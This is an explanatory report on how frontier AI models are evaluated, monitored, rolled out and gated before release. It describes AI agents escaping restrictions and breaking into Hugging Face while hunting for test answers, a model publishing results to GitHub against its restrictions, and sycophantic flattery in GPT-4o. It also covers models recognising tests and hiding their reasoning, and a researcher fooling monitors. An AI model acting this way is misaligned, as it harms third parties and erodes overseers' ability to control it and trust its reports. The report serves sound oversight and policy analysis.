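Outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a limit on how many requests they can send. Axios reports that they quickly reach the limit and can't finish large or thorough evaluations before launch. Suppose a comparison with the previous model needs 31,000 trials and the connection allows ten a minute. One group using it alone could finish in a little over two days, but four groups sharing it equally would each need nearly nine.

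SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had six calendar days with GPT-6 Astra, four of them working days. It had agreed to five working days and had already narrowed its assessment to fit, NPR reports. An assessment that takes 60 person-weeks would need 75 people working at once to finish in four working days. Few organisations could afford to keep that many experts waiting for the next model, and they would all share the same connection to the model.

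Computing costs also rise as tasks get longer. A hundred attempts at a ten-minute task take about 17 hours of the model's time. A hundred attempts at an eight-day task, like building the operating system that one engineer had Fable 5.2 build, take 19,200 hours. At the same hourly cost, the longer test is more than a thousand times as expensive. Testers can make fewer attempts, but then they are likely to miss behaviour that occurs only once every few hundred runs.

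Some test materials are also expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that he would have to buy these on the market for exploits, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. They would also become much less useful for testing once somebody published or fixed them.

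One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. This would be cheaper but would expose other people's systems to the test. That same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan thinks short deadlines, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all result from companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but that its need for this and for unreleased models gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. An evaluator with $71 million can hire more people and pay for more computing, but it can't make a company provide a model a month earlier.

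Companies can give much better access when they choose to. For its 2026 risk report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR says this let it state its conclusions without the caveats its earlier work needed. METR also thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than one assessment per release, at least for the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Periodic assessments would also need fewer people. Two reviews a year at each of four companies would occupy about 44 reviewers, even if each review took 240 person-weeks, four times the effort in the original calculation.

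Governments could demand access by law, but they would need the staff to use it. Josh Gottheimer, an American congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency, MeriTalk reports. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose the agency had 20 reviewers, with the same workload as in the earlier calculation. It could complete about 15 of the 40 reviews each year, and developers could release the other 25 models without one.

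### What monitoring costs the developer

Developers have far more computing power than outside testers, but they must divide it among safety work, training and serving customers. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, not counting the computing used to adjust their weights. OpenAI says the percentage varies substantially between different kinds of training and evaluation.

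OpenAI's monitoring system has several stages because reading everything closely would cost too much. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

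The estimate of 20% covers only the computers. The company's announcement gives no staffing figures, but it is easy to underestimate how many people are needed to cover all hours. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, if each works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year. Keeping one person on duty from each of the three teams would take about 15. OpenAI could manage with fewer if staff slept while on call, but half an hour is little time to wake up and decide whether an agent is attacking something.

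Investigating an incident adds to computing costs. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). IFP's budget rules would give a team of 55 reviewers about $2 million a year for computing. A public institute with that budget could not afford to repeat such an investigation and would have to rely on the developer's account.

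Stricter security also delayed some of OpenAI's own work. In August, many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI sensibly prioritized moving safety and alignment work, because it needed the results to decide whether to release the model.

### Can AI do the assurance work?

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If AI could also do most of a safety review, the number of human reviewers would matter much less.

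Some of the work can already be automated. IFP describes evaluators searching hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. METR had an AI system do part of this for GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR added that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

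METR's 2026 findings suggest that AI systems can take over much of the testing, but that choosing what to test will be harder to automate. AI agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at predicting what an opponent would do. A reviewer needs both skills to decide whether an analysis of how an attack could happen has missed an easier route.

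Automation can reduce the number of reviewers only so far, because people still have to do part of each review. Suppose that reviewers spend 45 of the 60 person-weeks in each review running tests and reading the results, and the other 15 choosing the tests, judging whether to trust them and making a recommendation. If AI does 90% of the routine work, each review takes 19.5 person-weeks and the institute needs about 18 reviewers instead of 55. If AI does all of the routine work, the institute still needs 14. If AI does all of the routine work but also helps companies release three times as many models, the institute needs 41.

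Those savings depend on whether the AI reviewer can be trusted. A model and its checker may have been trained in similar ways on much of the same data, so they may overlook the same things. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous faults and make their mistakes independently, together they miss only 1%. But if the second misses half of the faults the first missed, together they miss 5%. Running the same checker a hundred times could make the problem worse, because people could mistake its repeated agreement for strong evidence.

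Using checkers from different developers should reduce shared blind spots but may not eliminate them. Planted faults would reveal some of these blind spots, but reviewers can't plant kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, and those are the faults that shared blind spots are most likely to hide.

A model might also deceive its checker. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately with access to the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

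This is fairly good news for automated checking, as long as models need to reason in text that others can read. It would be much less reassuring if they learned to plan without writing anything down, or to write misleading reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor.

People also have to decide how far a result applies outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that this is very difficult, but he believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, is more worried. He wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. A faster AI reviewer could run many more tests, but that would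 not settle this disagreement if the models recognised most of them as tests.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also depended on information that automated testing could not have produced. OpenAI answered a list of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR would have needed OpenAI to provide those answers even if an AI system had been used to read them more quickly.

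## Can staged release, monitoring and rollback replace assurance before release?

Testers who get only a few days with a new model can't find everything, so a developer might use the launch to gather the missing evidence. In a staged rollout, it releases an update to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase. If something goes wrong, it withdraws the update and restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. This works well for faults that people notice quickly and the developer can undo, but it is a dangerous way to find out whether a model can help cause a catastrophe.

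### How a staged rollout works

1. The developer's staff use the new model for their own work.
2. A small group of customers or outside testers gets access, while the developer monitors how the model behaves.
3. The developer moves a random 1% of users to the new model, then perhaps 10%, then everyone. Because the choice is random, it can compare these users with those who still have the old version. Companies call this an A/B test.
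4. Before each step, the developer writes a stop rule, which sets out what it will measure, which results would halt the rollout and who can halt it.
5. If a result breaks the rule, the developer rolls the update back, fixes it and starts again from an early step.

The developer should write the stop rule in advance, because people can usually find an excuse for a bad result once a model is popular. Rollback needs preparation too. If the product has gained a new email tool since the last version, restoring only the old weights creates an untested combination. The developer has to restore the whole earlier configuration or check that the old model is safe with the new parts.

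The argument for staged release is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Users bring problems that testers didn't think of, and may keep a conversation going for weeks. Ordinary use may also expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's monitoring caught the side effect of the o4-mini update during real use in June 2025. But early users bear the risk of whatever the tests missed, often without knowing that they are part of a trial.

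### How many uses reveal a rare failure?

Let *p* be the probability that one use of a model causes a particular kind of harmful event. The chance that *n* independent uses cause no such event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an event occurs on average once per 100,000 uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has a 63% chance of including at least one. If monitors recognise only a share *q* of events, *pq* replaces *p* in the formula. When *q* is one tenth, the chance of recognising at least one event falls to about 10%.

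| True rate of events | Uses in the trial | Chance of at least one event | Chance of noticing one if monitors recognise a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 million | 26% | 3% |

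Monitors that recognise a tenth of events will, on average, miss nine before they catch the first.

If nobody notices an event in a trial of *n* uses, and monitors recognise a fraction *q* of events, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/(*nq*). With 100,000 uses and monitors that recognise a tenth of events, that limit is one event per 3,300 uses. If the developer then expanded to 10 million uses, up to 3,000 events could occur and still be consistent with the trial result. Expanding to 1 million uses first would limit the number to about 300, and the monitors would probably recognise enough of them for the developer to stop the rollout there.

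Developers rarely know what share of events their monitors recognise. They can estimate it by re-examining a random sample of the activity that the monitors passed. A more thorough reviewer checks 5% of the activity that OpenAI's first detectors don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether those detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the detectors always miss one kind, the reviewer will see at most about one in 20 cases of it.

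More sensitive monitors produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one use in 1,000, a trial of 100,000 uses produces about 100 false alarms, compared with perhaps one real event. Staff who are used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

The formula also assumes that use during the trial resembles later use. A hundred thousand requests from the company's engineers would mostly be about code. Very few would come from people in distress, and probably none from people trying to make a weapon. A failure that affects only those groups could go unnoticed throughout the internal stage.

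### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

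OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, said it "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considers that decision the biggest mistake.

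The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was fairly quick, and a review that took months could not have responded so fast. But the trial before launch had failed to detect a common fault. OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing, and more uses would not have fixed that, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users. People often enjoy flattery, so an A/B test that counts approval can make a sycophantic model look better. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

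OpenAI also went from a small trial to a full release in about a day. If it had paused at 1% of users, about five million weekly users would have had the update. That would probably have been enough to produce the same complaints, with a hundredth as many people exposed.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems with deception or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence of them is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment. So part of its response to a failed rollout was more assurance before release.

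### The long-running model

OpenAI's best evidence for staged release comes from a model that only its staff could use. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use, the model did things that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it published them on GitHub. A project's instructions had asked for results there, but OpenAI's restrictions should have prevented this.

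OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. OpenAI paused access to the model.
2. It turned the failures into new tests.
3. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as tasks went on.
4. It built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable when the overall result is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.
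5. It replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, then restored limited access.

In the replay, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It concluded that tests before deployment remain essential, but developers should combine them with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back.

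This is a good example of the method working as its supporters describe. Few people had access, somebody noticed the failures, and OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards before letting staff use it again. The episode also led to tests that testers might never have thought to write otherwise.

The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI did not say how many unwanted actions the new safeguards caught, and acknowledged that a model may not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. The replay also used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. A few weeks without incidents among a small group of users would not rule out a rare failure.

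OpenAI could not fully undo the GitHub post either. It closed the post quickly, but other participants in the project had already read it, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. The post contained a harmless technique for training a small language model, but closing it would have been much less useful if it had contained a customer's private data.

OpenAI disclosed the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Other developers could not learn from the failure in the meantime. OpenAI published its lesson from the failure on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

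### Four conditions

These two cases suggest that staging works when a harm is visible, prompt, limited and reversible.

| The harm has to be | If it isn't | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Nobody triggers the stop rule | A user copies dangerous advice and acts on it elsewhere |
| Prompt | The rollout finishes before the harm appears | A lonely user becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months |
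| Limited | One event is already too many | An agent disables part of a power grid |
| Reversible | The developer withdraws the model but the damage remains | Private medical records reach the public internet |

The GPT-4o update only partly met these conditions. Users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not reverse any decisions people had made over the weekend on the updated model's advice.

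Releasing a model to 1% of users first protects well against a fault that slightly inconveniences everyone, but much less well if that 1% includes one determined attacker.

Staging fails most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't recall downloaded weights, stop people from copying them or monitor how people use them. The developer can still offer the model on its own servers first, which will reveal ordinary faults. But that trial covers the model with the developer's filters and monitors, which people who run the weights themselves can leave out. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so the safety case has to be complete first. The stakes may rise soon, because OpenAI expects open-source models to reach capabilities comparable to those involved in the Hugging Face breach.

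Harms that develop slowly are harder to foresee. OpenAI said its design of the GPT-4o update had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer trial would help, but a harm that takes six months to develop would appear after GPT-5.6 Sol's planned five and a half months in ChatGPT. By then a typical user would have talked to several models, and researchers would struggle to tell which one had caused the harm. Rolling back the current model might not help if its predecessors had the same fault. Detecting these harms requires monitoring people for much longer than any one model is available.

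### The Hugging Face breach

A staged rollout can't protect the public from harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that week, played a smaller part.

The agents were trying to do well on the test, partly by finding its answers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some of these may have been impossible. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

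The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security response did not grasp the significance of the agents' earlier activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
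| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and found the connection to Hugging Face |
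| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research model and its relatives, including one version it had at first overlooked |

OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the break-in began and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Even then, it concerned a different part of the agents' activity. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose models had attacked it.

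The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judges that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The limited damage owes much to luck, because the agents were looking for test answers. Rollback was impossible because there was no release to withdraw and Hugging Face was not a user of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer the incident was like an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers.

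Internal use of a model can be more dangerous than public use in some ways, although staged rollouts usually start with staff on the assumption that this is the safest stage. Testers may remove safeguards to see what a model can do, and staff may connect it to company code, Slack and the wider internet. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. So the public version would probably have been much safer than the one the company was testing in private.

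Outsiders have little power over this stage. California law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for managing them. According to Transformer, companies in California can send their reports privately to a state office, where one adviser reviews them. The breach may not have counted as an incident that OpenAI had to report.

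### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI had monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It has since extended them to every training run and test involving its most capable models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By October, OpenAI had replayed the incident with its newest monitors and reported that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

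The replay is encouraging but overstates the monitors' performance, because OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind. Diario TI points out that nobody independent has published a check of the result. The real incident of 20 September, when an agent in training contacted a public chatbot, is better evidence. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Monitoring shortened the incident but did not prevent it, and an 11-day pause in training followed.

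OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a central system that checks whether each research job still has permission to run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that once someone orders a job to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job by default. This is sensible, because a safety system that let jobs run when it failed would give no protection when people most need it.

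But a faster switch would not have changed the decision of 27 June, when people saw an alert, investigated it and advised that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. The company has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. Its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is probably the more important reform, because OpenAI now expects responders who are uncertain to pause the work, whereas in June they could let the test continue.

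Independent evidence on that June decision is thin. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a scope that excludes the earlier warnings. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has yet tested the claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring under a new agreement, which may produce better evidence.

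### When is staging enough?

To decide sensibly how many people to include in the first stage of a rollout, a developer needs some idea of the worst the update could do to them or to anyone else. It therefore still has to argue in advance that the first stage can't do serious or lasting damage, though not that the update is safe for everyone. For many updates this narrower claim is easy to support, but for a dangerous model it may be nearly as hard to support as the broader one.

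| Update | Can staging replace prior assurance? | What to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| New page layout | Yes | That a rollback works |
| Faster serving software | Mostly | That the model still refuses harmful requests in automated tests |
| Friendlier tone | Partly | That the model still responds well to people in distress |
| Tool that sends email | No, but it helps to find faults | That the model can't send anything without the user's consent |
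| New top model | No, but it helps to find faults | That safeguards against severe misuse work, and that staff can contain the model during tests |
| Published weights | No | The full safety case |

OpenAI defends staged deployment but does not rely on it alone for severe risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level must have them during development. OpenAI also holds a safety review between stages. Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These rules address the risk that a model could do harm at the first stage, before a rollout has produced any evidence.

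Careful staging in four one-week steps would also take up half of the eight weeks between top models. A company that skipped from a small trial to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would lose most of the benefit. Rare failures would still get through. If a failure happens once in 10 million uses and monitors recognise a tenth of cases, the developer needs about 300 million uses for a 95% chance of noticing one. By then it will have happened about 30 times, which is tolerable for rude answers but not for real help with a weapon.

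## Should releases wait for completed assurance or a minimum review period?

A staged rollout can't show in advance that the first users of a new top model will be unable to do serious damage with it, so some assurance has to come before release. A release gate is a condition that a developer must meet before it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. A gate can hold a model back until the evidence meets a standard, however long that takes, or for a minimum review period, even if the evidence is already good. A deadline instead limits how long a reviewer can hold a model before the developer may go ahead.

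People often use "review period" for both minimums and deadlines, but only a minimum guarantees testing time. The two best-known American gates set 30-day deadlines, so neither guarantees any.

### The gates in December 2026

The table shows the main gates as they stood at the start of December. Congress had passed none of the bills.

| Gate | Who decides | What triggers it | How long | If the reviewer is late | Status |
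|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | The developer, after giving the government access | The National Security Agency (NSA) classes a model as a "covered frontier model" | Up to 30 days | The developer can release | In force, but voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally follow | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer can release | Referred to House committees |
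| Senate draft | The government, though a company could challenge it in court | The government judges a highly advanced model unsafe | No period announced | No rule announced | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | No waiting period reported | The developer can release | Anthropic has pitched it to lawmakers |
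| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must send a report | Putting a covered model on the EU market | No waiting period | The developer can release | In force for companies that signed |
| Dario Amodei's waiting period | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | A frontier model is much more capable than earlier ones | 60–90 days before it may help improve later models | The wait ends unless the agency extends it | Proposal; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
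| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | A model moves from research to internal use, or from there to release | No fixed length | The model stays at its present stage | In use |

The executive order applies to models that the NSA identifies, through classified tests, as having advanced cyber abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain that a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90. The order expressly bars its use to create mandatory licensing, but Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

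Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. It would make access compulsory and require developers to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Much would depend on how regulators defined a "substantial modification". New weights would probably count, but a looser filter might not. With a new top model every 58 days and reviews of up to 60 days, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have a model under review almost all the time.

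Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) reported in September that the negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would also let the government halt dangerous deployments.

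In the EU, developers that follow the Code of Practice have to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market, but they don't have to wait for an answer. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days late. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release. The reporting requirement still has some value, because a developer that writes down its reasoning before launch can't easily change it to fit what happens later.

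The US government has already shown that it can stop access to a model without a dedicated release rule. Anthropic halted access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June because of export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. With a dedicated rule, companies would at least know the requirements in advance.

### Who has to prove what?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model isn't released if reviewers can't tell whether it is safe. Anthropic's draft bill would allow the release of such a model because it would put the burden on the government.

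Anthropic's draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

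Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act on a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The word "imminent" in the draft bill may be a bigger obstacle than the threshold of 50 deaths. Suppose a model creates a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the threshold, but a judge could reasonably say that such an unlikely attack isn't imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

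GPT-6 Astra shows why the burden of proof matters. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra recognised tests around half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI presumably thought its safeguards were sufficient, since its framework requires that for release. But an outside reviewer who had only the testers' conclusion would have had to refuse the release under a safety-case rule, and could not have shown an imminent danger under Anthropic's rule.

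### What happens just before a deadline

Drug regulation provides the best evidence about reviewers working to a deadline. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for its promise to decide most applications by a set date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before these dates. It compared drugs approved in those two months with drugs approved at other times.

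| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. FDA officials also disputed the finding, writing to the journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and defended their main result.

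Later work gives the finding some support. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems as the others. But those reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so a fast review was not necessarily a bad one. Haste may not explain all of this, because easy cases probably finish early, while drugs with worrying or confusing evidence are still under discussion at the deadline.

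A deadline would put more pressure on reviewers under the American AI Security Act than it does at the FDA, because a developer could release its model if the NSA were late, whereas a drug stays off the market if the FDA is late. An NSA reviewer with an unanswered question on day 59 would have to make a hurried recommendation or lose the chance to make one.

If every model with an overdue review were kept off the market, an agency could block a company by doing nothing. A better rule might let the reviewer ask a court for more time, but only if it names the open question and the test that would answer it. The clock should also stop while the developer prepares answers, as it does at the FDA, so that a company can't use up the 60 days by replying slowly.

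### Gates that developers set for themselves

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Rodriguez paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. But release requirements that loosen when a rival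 is careless will offer the least protection when competition is most dangerous.

Both companies have nevertheless slowed some of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was strengthening its safeguards and preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in the meantime. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough to restart, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

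OpenAI's September proposal, which would let senior managers veto a frontier training run after reading its safety documentation, is a more formal gate. The details make the proposal stronger than a demand for more documents:

- The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this, according to IT之家.
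- A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.
- Developers would measure how often a model recognises tests, and set limits that would block further work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also describes records of the agents' activity that nobody could alter.
- Staff would be able to trace everything a misaligned model had been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they could undo its influence.

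The first of these rules may matter most, because a manager who loses nothing when a safety case turns out to be wrong has little reason to delay a run. If the manager's pay depended on the case being right, they would probably read it.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so OpenAI relies on its stage reviews for internal use and release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets wider access, safety has to depend more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI says its safety advisers "may" review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Outside reviewers do not get a vote on them.

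Ryan Greenblatt expected companies to fall short of a full safety case. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he considers cases strong enough to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. His argument has two parts. First, companies probably couldn't make such a case within a few years:

1. They would have to protect a model's weights from thieves working for well-funded governments, which is very difficult to do quickly.
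2. They would have to rule out scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. Present methods can't do this with much confidence.
3. Earlier AI systems could speed up the work on both problems, but probably not by enough.

Second, he thinks a company without such a case would be unlikely to stop on its own, because its competitors would continue. A rule requiring full assurance would therefore amount to a long pause if governments enforced it, and without enforcement, companies would ignore or weaken it.

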